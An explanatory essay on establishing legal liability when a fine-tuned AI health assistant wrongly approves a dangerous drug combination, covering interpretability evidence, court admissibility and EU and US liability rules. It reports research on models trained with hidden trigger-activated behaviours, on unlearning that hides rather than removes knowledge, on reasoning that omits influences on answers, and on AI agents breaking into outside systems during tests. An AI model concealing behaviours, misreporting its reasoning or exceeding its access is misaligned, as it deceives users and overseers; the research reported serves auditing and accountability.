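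To trace how a model reached an answer, the expert starts from a single word of output and calculates how much each feature contributed to it. The expert then repeats the calculation for the features that contributed to those, keeping only the strongest links. This produces a diagram of a circuit, which the expert can check by changing parts of the circuit. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons describe the computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and traced circuits directly through neurons. In the patient's case, such a diagram might lead from the name of her blood thinner to the risk of bleeding, and show that an instruction to be brief blocked the warning.

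Training data needs a different method. An influence function estimates how much likelier an answer would become if training had given slightly more weight to one example. For an answer *a* and a training example *z*, the usual estimate is

∇log p(*a*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇log p(*z*)

The first term is the direction in which moving the weights would make the answer more likely, and the last is the direction in which training on the example moves them. The estimate is large when the two directions are similar. H, a matrix that describes how sharply the training error rises as the weights move, corrects for the rest of the training. It has one row for every weight, so researchers can only approximate it.

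For the integrator's data, the expert can do better than an estimate by removing the suspicious conversations and fine-tuning again. The fine-tuning in the earlier example took 3 × 10^19 operations. At 4 × 10^14 operations a second, a realistic speed for a modern data-centre chip, that is about 21 hours on one chip, so the expert could repeat it several times. Repeating the original training, at 10^25 operations, would take about seven million chip-hours, so a court is likely to get only an estimate for the developer's data.

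### The assistant before and after fine-tuning

In the earlier example, the original model approved the dangerous combination in 2% of runs and the fine-tuned one in 10%. That makes the integrator's fine-tuning the main suspected cause, but it does not show what happened to the warning.

Fine-tuning normally keeps a model's structure, so each neuron in the fine-tuned model has a counterpart in the original. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, published by Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared such pairs in open-weight models deliberately trained to have flaws, such as behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour.

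An expert could apply the same idea to the patient's assistant:

1. Run her recorded question, with its full context, through both models and record every neuron's activation.
2. Pick out the neurons that changed most, and use other drug questions to find out what they do.
3. Copy the original model's values for those neurons into the assistant, and count how often the wrong answer still appears.
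4. Do the same with an equal number of randomly chosen neurons, as a control.

Suppose that 40 neurons that respond to bleeding risk are much less active in the assistant than in the developer's model. Restoring their activity cuts wrong answers from 10% to 3%, while restoring 40 random neurons changes nothing. The weakened neurons then account for seven of the eight percentage points that fine-tuning added, which is strong evidence that the integrator's training suppressed a working warning. If neither model has neurons that respond to this pair of drugs, the developer looks more responsible, although the integrator still left out the drug-interaction check. If the original warning was so weak that almost any fine-tuning would remove it, both companies contributed, and the developer has to explain why it sold fine-tuning without mentioning this weakness.

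Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in the original training. The integrator could therefore reply that the habit of brisk reassurance came from the developer, and that the customer-service conversations only strengthened it. This argument would not defeat the patient's claim, because the integrator is the assistant's manufacturer, but it could affect how the two companies share the cost.

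The same research tested methods meant to remove hazardous knowledge from a model and found that most appear to hide it instead. If fine-tuning likewise hid the assistant's knowledge of the interaction, restoring the warning might have taken little effort, which would help the patient argue that a safer design was available. The finding is also a reason to doubt a company's claim that it has removed a dangerous behaviour from its model.

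### How much of a model researchers can explain

In March 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced individual answers through Claude 3.5 Haiku reported satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to trace. The patient's question came with instructions, a medication record and earlier messages, which could easily run to thousands of words. AI agents now do much of the tracing work, but the extra labour does not make the method more accurate.

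In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread neurons like the well-known one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Until recently, many researchers thought individual neurons were too muddled to study. Preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, as two "poles". Roughly 90% of poles had one main job, about 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% remained unexplained. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single job.

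Other researchers objected within days. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks the essay stretches the word "readable" too far, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). *MIT Technology Review Reports Researcher's Claim* (2026) cites Chris Potts of Stanford, who considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Cammarata and Hilton may both be roughly right, because naming the main job of most neurons is much easier than explaining what billions of connections do together.

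Goodfire followed the essay with measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Its neurons are divided into groups called experts, only some of which handle any given word. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations at each step, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote short descriptions of neurons. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones simulated from its description undid 73% of the recoverable damage from switching the neuron off, so a good description still leaves out about a quarter of what the neuron does.

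Even with these results, a whole answer is not easy to follow. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs to stay within the same 2.9% limit. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 per token in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. A 50-token answer from the largest would involve about 14 million neuron activations. The post has not yet tested Cammarata's 90% figure.

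Anthropic's work supports part of Cammarata's case. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. They found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron is active for two topics that look unrelated, the author of the fourth Gospel and a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper, but it adds the name "John" for both. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though those neurons generally represent related concepts. An expert should therefore not expect to find one neuron for the patient's drug interaction.

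If an expert could interpret a model's neurons, they could testify about parts of the model itself. This would resolve the objection about approximations, but the expert would still have to show how those parts produced the answer.

### When two explanations fit equally well

An explanation can correctly predict a model's outputs while describing steps the model never takes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has behavioural faithfulness if it matches the model's outputs, and explanatory faithfulness if it also matches the internal steps. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they cite two research teams that studied the same task and produced seemingly valid but contradictory explanations of the same model.

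Nobody knows how often this happens in large models, but researchers can measure it in tiny ones. In an earlier 2025 paper, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained a very small network on a simple logical task and searched exhaustively for explanations. They found 85 different circuits that each reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and on average they could interpret each circuit in more than 500 ways.

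Interpretability methods can also produce false explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a study in which standard brain-imaging methods found signs of social emotion in a dead fish. The paper reports that common interpretability methods, even ones that test causes, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. It recommends treating an explanation as a statistical estimate, testing it against stated alternatives and reporting the uncertainty. A court could reasonably demand the same, which is why the comparison of the patient's assistant needs to include the random neurons.

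Disagreement between experts about why a model gave a wrong answer does not always matter legally. One expert may testify that fine-tuning weakened a warning, and another that it strengthened the model's tendency to reassure customers. If both trace the wrong answer to the integrator's training, the judge does not have to choose between their explanations.

### Is an explanation necessary?

Grozdanovski, in *The Explanations One Needs for the Explanations One Gives*, argues that courts cannot decide these cases fairly without explainable AI. The argument concerns the new Product Liability Directive and the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission had not yet withdrawn. It runs roughly as follows:

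1. A fair trial requires access to a court, comparable means for both sides and a real chance to contest the evidence.
2. In a dispute over AI, the parties can do this only if they understand what caused the harmful output.
3. The EU's rules on evidence mainly produce information about whether the company met legal standards, such as those in the AI Act.
4. That information does not reveal how the system works or why it produced the output.
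5. A fair trial therefore also requires explanations of the system's workings and of the particular output.

Premise 4 is right, because a complete file of safety documents might contain no facts about the patient's conversation. The weak point is premise 2, because "what caused the output" can mean either the company's choice without which the output would not have appeared or the internal process that produced it. The law requires the first, and the expert can often establish it by rerunning the question without that choice.

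Courts have long decided product cases without knowing the full mechanism. Thalidomide's maker withdrew the drug in 1961 because it was causing severe birth defects, and families received compensation in the 1970s. Researchers did not identify the main protein through which it does the damage until 2010. In *Sanofi Pasteur* (2017), a man had developed multiple sclerosis soon after a hepatitis B vaccination, and research had neither confirmed nor ruled out a link. The EU's Court of Justice held that national judges may still infer a defect and causation from serious, specific and consistent evidence, such as the short interval and the lack of a family history of the disease.

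In *A Vision on What Explanations of Autonomous Systems are of Interest*, Buiten, Dennis and Schwammberger argue that explanations of AI systems should match what a claimant must prove. They accept that a court may not always need a detailed understanding of what happened, since it can also ask whether the producer tested the system adequately for its environment. They would not let a producer argue in its defence that nobody knows what an AI system does.

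An explanation is therefore useful but not generally necessary. Grozdanovski's argument is more persuasive when applied to defendants, whose rights the paper also discusses. If a court presumes that the integrator's product was defective or caused the injury, the integrator has to disprove this, and it may need evidence from inside a model that only the developer can inspect.

### Getting the evidence admitted

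In American federal courts, a judge decides whether the jury may hear an expert. *Reliability and Admissibility of AI-Generated Forensic Evidence in Criminal Trials* (Singh and Devi, 2026) lists the five factors that *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993) gave judges to consider. The table applies them to the two kinds of evidence the patient might offer.

| Factor | Replay test | Analysis of the model's internals |
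|---|---|---|
| Can others test the method? | Yes, with access to the system | Yes, with access to the weights |
| Peer review and publication | It uses ordinary experimental statistics | Mixed, since much recent work appears on companies' own websites |
| Known or potential error rate | The expert can calculate the sampling error | None for the questions a court asks |
| Standards for applying it | Few specific to AI, but established rules for experiments | No agreed ones |
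| General acceptance | Controlled comparison is widely accepted | Researchers disagree about basic points |

Judges apply the factors flexibly, so evidence that is weak on one may still be admitted. But the Supreme Court added in *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997) that a judge can exclude an opinion if the gap between the data and the conclusion is too great. An expert who restores 40 neurons and counts the warnings stays close to the data, but would go well beyond it by testifying that the assistant "wanted to please her." Some states still use the older *Frye* test, which depends on general acceptance in the field, and internal analysis would be harder to admit there.

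#### Proposed Rule 707

A proposed federal rule on AI evidence would change little for the patient. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, published proposed Rule 707 for comment in August 2025. In May 2026 it decided not to move ahead for now and redrafted the rule for further study. Lexvisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reports that the American Bar Association calls the rule redundant and that a conference on the draft is planned for autumn 2026. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the Justice Department argued the rule "would serve little purpose". Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect, and Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges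 Protest* describes officials as close to shelving the project.

The proposed rule would cover AI output that a party offers without an expert, if the same statement from a human witness would count as expert testimony. But an expert would normally present an interpretability analysis. Rule 702, the existing rule on experts, already covers AI that an expert uses to reach a conclusion, including an AI agent that chose the neurons or wrote their descriptions.

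Rule 707 might apply if the patient asked the assistant why it had approved the painkiller and offered a screenshot of its reply as proof of the reason. Under the redraft, she would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced that reply. She needs no expert for her screenshot of the original answer, because she offers it to prove what the assistant told her.

#### Experts in European courts

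German and French judges usually appoint an expert themselves, set the questions and decide how much weight the report deserves. They do not screen experts for a jury. The patient can commission her own report, but a German court treats it as part of her argument, not as independent expert evidence. This system spares her a contest between hired experts and lets a judge accept the limited parts of an analysis while ignoring the speculative ones. But it relies heavily on one person in a field where few people are qualified and many of those work for developers.

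The patient must be able to challenge the expert's work. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a court-appointed expert investigated a young woman's death in hospital and interviewed staff without her parents present. The European Court of Human Rights found the trial unfair because the report was likely to decide a technical question that the judges could not assess themselves, and the parents had no effective chance to comment on it. The patient's own adviser should see which neurons and controls the expert has chosen while the expert can still change them.

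### Does any method have a known error rate?

Fingerprint comparison is an example of a method with a known error rate. In a 2011 study, 169 examiners compared prints whose sources the researchers knew. The examiners wrongly declared a match for 0.1% of the pairs from different people and wrongly ruled out a match for 7.5% of the pairs from the same person.

No interpretability method seems to have a comparable figure for identifying which company's training produced an answer. The published numbers measure other things. For example, Tigges and colleagues report that their neuron descriptions predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron will fire in a passage, compared with random text. If a neuron fired in one passage in 1,000 and the predictions were wrong 5% of the time in both directions, about 98% of the predicted firings would be false alarms. An expert with access to the model would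 measure the activation directly, so both the 95% figure and this weakness may be irrelevant in court.

Researchers could measure a relevant error rate by preparing 200 fine-tuned models, half of which lost a drug warning in fine-tuning and half of which never had one. Analysts who did not know which was which would then try to identify the training stage responsible for each missing warning. If they blamed the wrong stage for eight of the models, the error rate would be 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 8%. Shone and Dunlap's use of models with deliberately trained flaws is a step toward such a test. The result would apply only to similar models and failures, and researchers would have to repeat the test as models changed.

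### The model's own account

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the developer or integrator may log it. The patient can also ask the assistant afterwards why it answered as it did. Both accounts can be wrong about the model's computation, and although they resemble testimony, nobody can cross-examine the model.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning discloses what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one option. When a model changed its answer to follow the hint, the hint appeared in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning 25% of the time and in DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested for a different fault by asking whether one thing was larger than another and then reversing the question. GPT-4o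 mini gave contradictory answers with plausible arguments for 13% of the pairs, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it reasoned first, did so for only 0.04%. These models are now old, and the two results differ so much that a court should ask which kind of unfaithful reasoning is relevant.

A mention of an instruction in a model's written reasoning can be strong evidence that the instruction influenced its answer, but the lack of a mention is only weak evidence that it did not. Suppose the judge thinks it 50% likely that the instruction against referrals influenced the patient's answer. Suppose also that the reasoning would mention the instruction 25% of the time if it did influence the answer, and 2% of the time if it did not. A mention then raises the probability of influence to about 93%, while the lack of one lowers it only to 43%. The expert can then test whether the instruction mattered by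 deleting it and running the question again. Companies often show users only a summary of the reasoning, so the patient should ask for the original text.

A model's explanation of its output after the fact is even weaker evidence, because the model has to reconstruct its reasons from the conversation. When Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it described the standard method of carrying the one. But inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit.

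Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports. The statement must be about the model that makes it, and the state it describes must have helped cause the statement. Šekrst traced statements about consciousness through the training of small open models and found that none of the models met both conditions. Much of what they said about themselves came from example dialogues that people had chosen for training. The conditions also fit the reasons a model gives for a medical answer, although Šekrst did not study those. If customer-service training taught the assistant to say that it always puts members' safety first, that sentence is evidence about the training and not about her answer.

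Some models may have a little genuine access to their own internal states. In an October 2025 experiment, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic inserted concepts into Claude Opus 4.1's internal activity and asked whether it noticed anything. With the best settings, the model detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. A judge would give little weight to a human witness who noticed only one event in five.

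### Who owns the tools

The developer runs the patient's fine-tuned assistant on its own servers, so the expert needs its permission or a court order to examine the weights. The expert may also need help from the developer's engineers. Most published methods come from work on open-weight models. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) notes that outsiders do not know whether Goodfire's techniques apply to laboratories' unpublished designs, though some of the techniques probably do. A developer may have better tools of its own, but nobody else can check how well they work.

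The developer also has a stake in the result, because a finding that fine-tuning removed the warning moves the blame to the integrator. In *Sara Lind Eggertsdóttir v. Iceland* (2007), Iceland's Supreme Court had relied on a medical board that included employees of the hospital being sued. The European Court of Human Rights found the proceedings unfair. An analysis by the developer's staff deserves similar suspicion, even if every measurement is correct, because the staff choose which neurons to examine and which results to present.

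A court could let the developer's engineers run the analysis but not design it. The expert would set the comparisons and controls in advance and watch the engineers work. The expert would also include a few copies of the model altered to have known faults, to test whether the method finds the faults. The integrator has good reason to check everything and has more money than the patient. If the patient sues only the insurer, the insurer may have neither the expertise nor the motive to check.

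All this would be easier if the integrator had downloaded an open-weight model. The integrator would hold the fine-tuned weights, anyone could obtain the original weights, and an expert could compare the two without the developer's help.

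## Shifting the burden of proof, and the dispute over EU liability rules

Even a good expert may not be able to tell which failure produced the wrong answer, for example because the developer has retired the model. The claimant normally bears the burden of proof and would then lose the case. Legislators can shift some or all of that burden to the companies, and EU politicians have argued for years about how much to shift.

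### Four ways to deal with missing proof

There are four main options, shown here with the patient's claim against the integrator:

- Under a rebuttable presumption, the claimant proves one fact and the court infers another unless the company disproves it. If the patient proves that the integrator withheld its instructions, for example, the court could presume that the assistant was defective.
- Under a full reversal of the burden, she does not have to prove that first fact. The integrator has to prove that its assistant was not defective, and loses if the judge cannot tell.
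- Under strict liability for the harm itself, it makes no difference whether the assistant was defective. German law treats cars this way. The keeper of a car generally pays for the injuries it causes on the road, even if the car was sound and the driver careful.
- Strict liability with compulsory insurance adds someone who can pay. EU law requires liability insurance for cars, so a crash victim does not depend on the driver's savings.

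Liability under the Product Liability Directive is strict in that it does not depend on fault, but the product must still be defective. People who call for strict liability for AI often want a stronger version that drops the defect requirement as well.

Even then, the patient would have to prove that the assistant said yes and that she took the painkiller because of that answer. The only evidence of the answer may be a log, which the insurer can delete.

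Insurance would be cheap in her case. If the assistant's dangerous answers cause four bleeds a year at €30,000 each, roughly as in the earlier example, covering them would cost 24 cents a year per member, with 500,000 members, before administrative costs. The developer would be harder to insure, because one flaw in its model could appear in hundreds of products and the claims would arrive at once.

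### The presumptions in Article 10

Article 10 of the European Union's Product Liability Directive keeps the ordinary rule that the claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but adds five rebuttable presumptions.

| What the claimant establishes | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence under Article 9 | Defect |
| The product breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm she suffered | Defect |
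| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | Defect |
| The product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect | Causation |
| Proof is excessively difficult, and the defect or the causal link is likely | Defect, causation or both |

The presumption for non-disclosure is the simplest for the patient, but it does not cover records that a company deleted before she sued. Deleting records early therefore protects a company better than refusing to hand them over. It is also unclear whether the integrator's refusal to disclose would count against an insurer that disclosed everything it had.

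A breach of a safety rule helps her only if the rule is meant to prevent injuries like hers. A developer that publishes no summary of its training content breaches the AI Act, but that rule is not meant to prevent injuries such as bleeding. The Act's duties for high-risk systems would be more useful, but they do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest and may never cover her assistant. She might do better with the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which already requires outside certification of most software that informs treatment decisions. If the assistant is a medical device and the integrator launched it without a certificate, she can show a breach.

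The recitals give the example of a glass bottle that explodes in normal use as an obvious malfunction. An answer about another member's prescription might also qualify. But a wrong "yes" that is fluent and confident looks just like a correct answer, and it might take a pharmacist to notice the error. The patient would also have to prove that the malfunction caused her injury, because this presumption does not cover causation.

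The presumption about typical damage could help her most. If she proves that the assistant was defective because it lacked a drug-interaction check, a stomach bleed is the kind of harm that defect would typically cause. The court then presumes the whole causal link, apparently including the hard-to-prove point that she would have listened to a warning.

How much this presumption helps her depends on what the insurer must do to rebut it. The Directive does not specify how convinced the judge has to be, so national law probably decides. On the earlier estimates for the three links in her chain (75%, 60% and 90%), there is about a 40% chance that the defect caused her injury and a 60% chance that it did not. In Ireland, where the standard is more likely than not, 60% is enough to rebut the presumption, and she loses. In Germany, the insurer would have to firmly convince the court that the defect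 made no difference, and 60% falls well short. The high German standard therefore helps her here, although it hurts her on anything she has to prove herself.

Legislators wrote the last presumption with AI in mind, and the recitals give the example of a causal link that the claimant could prove only by explaining the inner workings of an AI system. She has to argue that proof is excessively difficult, but she does not have to prove that difficulty or explain how the model works. The court considers whether proof is still excessively difficult after any disclosure, so the integrator can reply that she has the records and that a replay test costs little. That reply is much weaker if the developer has retired the old version of the model, which the test needs.

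#### What "likely" leaves open

For the last presumption, the patient must also show that the defect or the causal link is likely. The Directive does not define "likely". The natural reading is a probability above 50%, which would greatly help German claimants but do almost nothing in Ireland, where a claimant with a 51% case already wins. An Irish claimant could argue that "likely" must therefore mean less, such as a serious possibility. The companies would answer that legislators justified the presumption in the recitals by the high degree of probability that national laws often require, and so were not trying to help claimants who face a lower standard. The companies seem to have the better argument, but only the Court of Justice can settle the question.

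It is also unclear how the presumptions combine. Suppose the judge thinks it 60% likely that the assistant was defective and, if it was, 60% likely that the defect caused the bleed. Article 10 allows the court to presume both, although the probability that both are true is only 36%.

She may not need the second 60%, for causation. Once the court has presumed a defect, she can argue that the defect is "established" and that her bleed is typical of it, which would trigger the separate presumption of causation. The text seems to allow this, since a presumed fact counts as proved unless someone disproves it. A 60% case on the defect alone could then win the claim, unless the company disproves the defect or the link.

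### What the AI Liability Directive would have changed

The European Commission designed the AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, which Article 10 does not cover. It would have applied to any victim, including businesses, and to any damage that national law compensates. The Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) updated the 2022 text to match the final AI Act.

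Under Article 3, a court could order a company to disclose evidence before the claimant sued, if her claim was plausible and the company had already refused her request. Once she had sued, the court could also order disclosure from companies she was not suing, if she had first made all proportionate attempts to get the evidence from the defendant. It could also order companies to preserve evidence. The Product Liability Directive requires none of this. But Article 3 applied only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, so the patient probably could not have used it.

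Article 4 dealt with causation, but only with the link between the company's fault and the system's output. Suppose the integrator had carelessly failed to test the assistant on drug questions. The court would have presumed that this fault led to the wrong answer if the patient met three conditions:

- She proved the fault, and the duty that the integrator breached was directly intended to protect against such harm. Failing to file a document with a regulator would not count.
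- It was reasonably likely that the fault influenced the answer.
- She proved that the answer gave rise to her injury.

If the system was not high-risk, the court also had to find that it would be excessively difficult for the claimant to prove the link. The presumption therefore covered the link that a replay test can often establish. She still had to prove that she took the painkiller because of the answer and that the painkiller caused the bleed, neither of which a replay test can show.

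One recital would have narrowed the law further by excluding harm caused by a human assessment and a human act where the AI system had only provided information or advice. The European Commission reasoned that AI does not make such harm harder to trace. The insurer would have argued that the patient considered the advice and swallowed the pills herself. She could have replied that the exclusion was meant for people such as doctors, whose own mistake is the wrongful act. On a broad reading, the recital would have excluded most of the harm that language models cause by answering questions.

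### The burden shift the applicant already has

Agence Europe's *AI liability directive should be extended and include strict liability* says the proposal would fill the Product Liability Directive's gaps on risks such as discrimination. The applicant would have gained little from the proposal. He could have used Article 3 only if the landlord's tool was high-risk, for example because it assessed creditworthiness. Under Article 4, he would first have had to prove the point he finds hardest, that someone had breached a duty such as the ban on discrimination. He would also have had to prove that he didn't get the flat because of his low rank. If the landlord had read the applications himself, the recital on human assessments might have excluded the claim.

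EU equality law already gives more help with proof to a person who claims that a landlord discriminated against him. Under Article 8 of the Race Equality Directive of 2000, he has to establish facts from which the court may presume discrimination. The burden of proof on the discrimination itself then shifts to the landlord, who has to prove that there was none.

The rule works well against opaque systems. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish employer paid men almost 7% more than women on average, and employees could not see how it calculated individual supplements. The Court of Justice held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average across a fairly large group, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A landlord who cannot explain how his software ranks people would face much the same burden.

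The applicant still needs those first facts. In *Meister* (2012), a rejected job applicant asked whether the employer had hired someone else and on what criteria. The Court held that she had no right to this information, but that the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count towards the presumption. The rental applicant should therefore ask the landlord for the ranking and keep a record of any refusal.

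If the landlord lets many flats, the applicant could also test his decisions from outside. Suppose friends send in 40 pairs of applications that are identical except for the surname. In 16 pairs, only one application gets a viewing, and in 14 of those it is the one with the common local surname. Chance alone would produce a result at least that lopsided about 0.2% of the time. This would be strong evidence for a presumption, and the applicant would not have to show whether the software or the landlord was responsible.

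The burden of proof can also shift on the question of loss. In *Draehmpaehl* (1997), a case about sex discrimination in hiring, the Court held that an employer must prove the applicant would not have got the job anyway if it wants to pay less compensation on that ground, because it has all the applications. A court could reasonably apply the same reasoning to a landlord. But none of this helps the applicant if the tool marked him down for a reason that equality law does not cover.

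### How the EU dropped the proposal

In 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI systems. The Commission's proposal of 28 September 2022 instead used the lighter presumptions, with a review after five years that could have led to strict liability and compulsory insurance. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, lawmakers suspended work on the proposal until they had adopted the AI Act. In September 2024, a study by the Parliament's research service recommended extending the proposal to general-purpose AI and turning it into a regulation on software liability.

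The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposed directive. In May, the Parliament's internal market committee gave its opinion that such a directive was premature and unnecessary. Axel Voss, the German centre-right member responsible for the proposal, disagreed. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that he and Benifei, an Italian Socialist, asked the Commission to update the directive and include it in its next package of digital laws. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025.

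The Parliament could have challenged the withdrawal in court, but on 3 December 2025 its Legal Affairs Committee voted by an overwhelming majority not to. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reported that centre-right opposition was decisive, and that progressive members stopped pushing for a challenge to avoid harming their case in another lawsuit.

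The dispute resumed in 2026, after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during tests. In a plenary debate on 22 October, Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules, which the centre-right opposed. *When AI chatbots harm children, who is responsible?* (2026), published on 10 November by Renew Europe, the Parliament's liberal group, notes that the Commission had said it would assess whether a new proposal was warranted. The group wants that assessment to consider how easily families can get redress.

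### Are the existing rules enough?

The Commission's case is partly practical. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports that Commissioner Jozef Síkela told the Parliament that the Commission had supported the directive, but national governments were reluctant and no agreement was in sight. He added that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, who heads the Commission's work on technology, considers the AI Act enough to address the risks of autonomous agents. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member of the Parliament, argues that Europe can shape global rules only if it also leads in developing AI.

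The argument depends on the assumptions that safety rules prevent most harm, that product liability pays for the rest, and that another law would cost developers more than it gave victims. Benifei objects that fines under the AI Act punish companies without compensating anyone. Many of the Act's duties also do not apply yet. For example, certain deployers of high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027 (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). And product liability law does not cover discrimination or harm to businesses.

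Both sides also appeal to legal certainty. In its proposal, the European Commission warned that without common rules companies would face 27 different liability regimes. It cited a 2020 survey in which liability was the most common external obstacle to adopting AI, named by 43% of companies that planned to adopt it but had not yet done so. The warning seems to have been right, since Italy's AI law of September 2025 authorises the government to write its own rules on the burden of proof. But the directive would not have prevented this, because it let member states adopt rules more favourable to claimants.

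Industry was less hostile to the original idea than its withdrawal might suggest. In the Commission's 2021–22 consultation, which drew 233 responses, most businesses considered strict liability disproportionate and warned against shifting the burden of proof entirely. Easing the burden had more support, particularly among small and medium-sized companies. Small integrators have good reason to fear a full reversal, because they would have to prove that a model they cannot inspect was not at fault. The consultation ended before ChatGPT was released, so views may have changed.

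The Greens' Kim van Sparrentak compares AI companies to the maker of a phone charger that explodes at home, who has to pay for the damage. The comparison is fair, but it mostly supports a law the EU already has, the new Product Liability Directive, which will treat software much like chargers. Her case for a new act is stronger where the directive has gaps. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that she wants the new act to cover testing and development.

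#### Strict liability for high-risk systems

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), a study for the Parliament, rejects both the proposal and its withdrawal. It recommends strict liability for high-risk systems, with a single operator responsible to the victim. The operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits economically from it, and could then seek a contribution from the other companies.

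Bertolini starts from the view that liability law should mainly compensate victims cheaply and predictably. The 1985 product liability directive did this badly, since few victims sued and fewer won. The 2024 version adds presumptions but still makes liability depend on a product's lack of safety, and AI can do harm even when its makers were careful. If a single company is liable in every case, it can buy insurance and include the cost in its prices. Bertolini ranks adopting the withdrawn AI liability directive unchanged as worse than having no directive, because its complicated presumptions would have helped claimants little and made later reform harder.

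That criticism of the withdrawn text is convincing. The alternative would make it much easier to find the defendant, but it might help neither claimant, because neither the patient's assistant nor the landlord's tool is clearly high-risk. It is also hard to say who has "control" when the insurer offers the app, the integrator updates it and the developer runs the model. The study suggests using the AI Act's definitions of provider and deployer instead, which would be clearer but would mean there was no longer a single defendant. Bertolini expects strict liability to make disclosure and presumptions largely redundant. That is plausible for a robot that runs someone over, but the patient would still need the log of her conversation to prove causation.

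#### Strict liability for general-purpose systems

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has argued for strict liability for general-purpose systems in particular. Its main reason is that developers control the design, training data and test results, while their contracts shift liability to companies that can do little to test the model. Strict liability would give developers a reason to fix a flaw once for everyone.

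It is hard to decide which harms the developers of general-purpose models should pay for. Suppose a model correctly tells a user that a painkiller suits most people, and she takes it and has a rare allergic reaction. The answer contributed to her injury, but nothing was wrong with it. If the law drops the requirement of a defect, it needs some other limit on liability, or developers will have to pay when people are harmed by following good advice. Cars raise this problem less because they injure people directly, in collisions. For language models, it seems better to keep the defect requirement and make defects easier to prove.

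### American proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a July 2026 model bill for American states, takes this approach. It would classify advanced general-purpose models as products under state law, even when developers supply them as a service, and would treat the developer as the manufacturer. The claimant would still have to show a defect, but the court would consider whether people could realistically intervene, how the developer tested the model and what safeguards it maintained.

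The bill would help a patient in the same position in the United States. The developer could avoid liability as manufacturer only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration proximately caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning would not count as a substantial alteration. The developer could not argue that the model had acted autonomously, a defence that California has barred since January 2026. It would also have to keep test results and logs for at least six years, and if any were missing, the court could infer that they would have hurt the developer's case. A similar rule on records would close the gap that Article 10 leaves for companies that delete them early, and the EU could adopt one without changing who is liable.

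The bill would cover harm that occurs after it takes effect, regardless of when the developer released the model, whereas whether the EU's new rules apply depends on when the product reached the market. The bill would also void contracts that make other companies indemnify the developer. That provision may not remove a cap on what the developer owes an integrator, so a small integrator might still bear most of the loss. The bill is a template and has no force until a state legislature enacts it.

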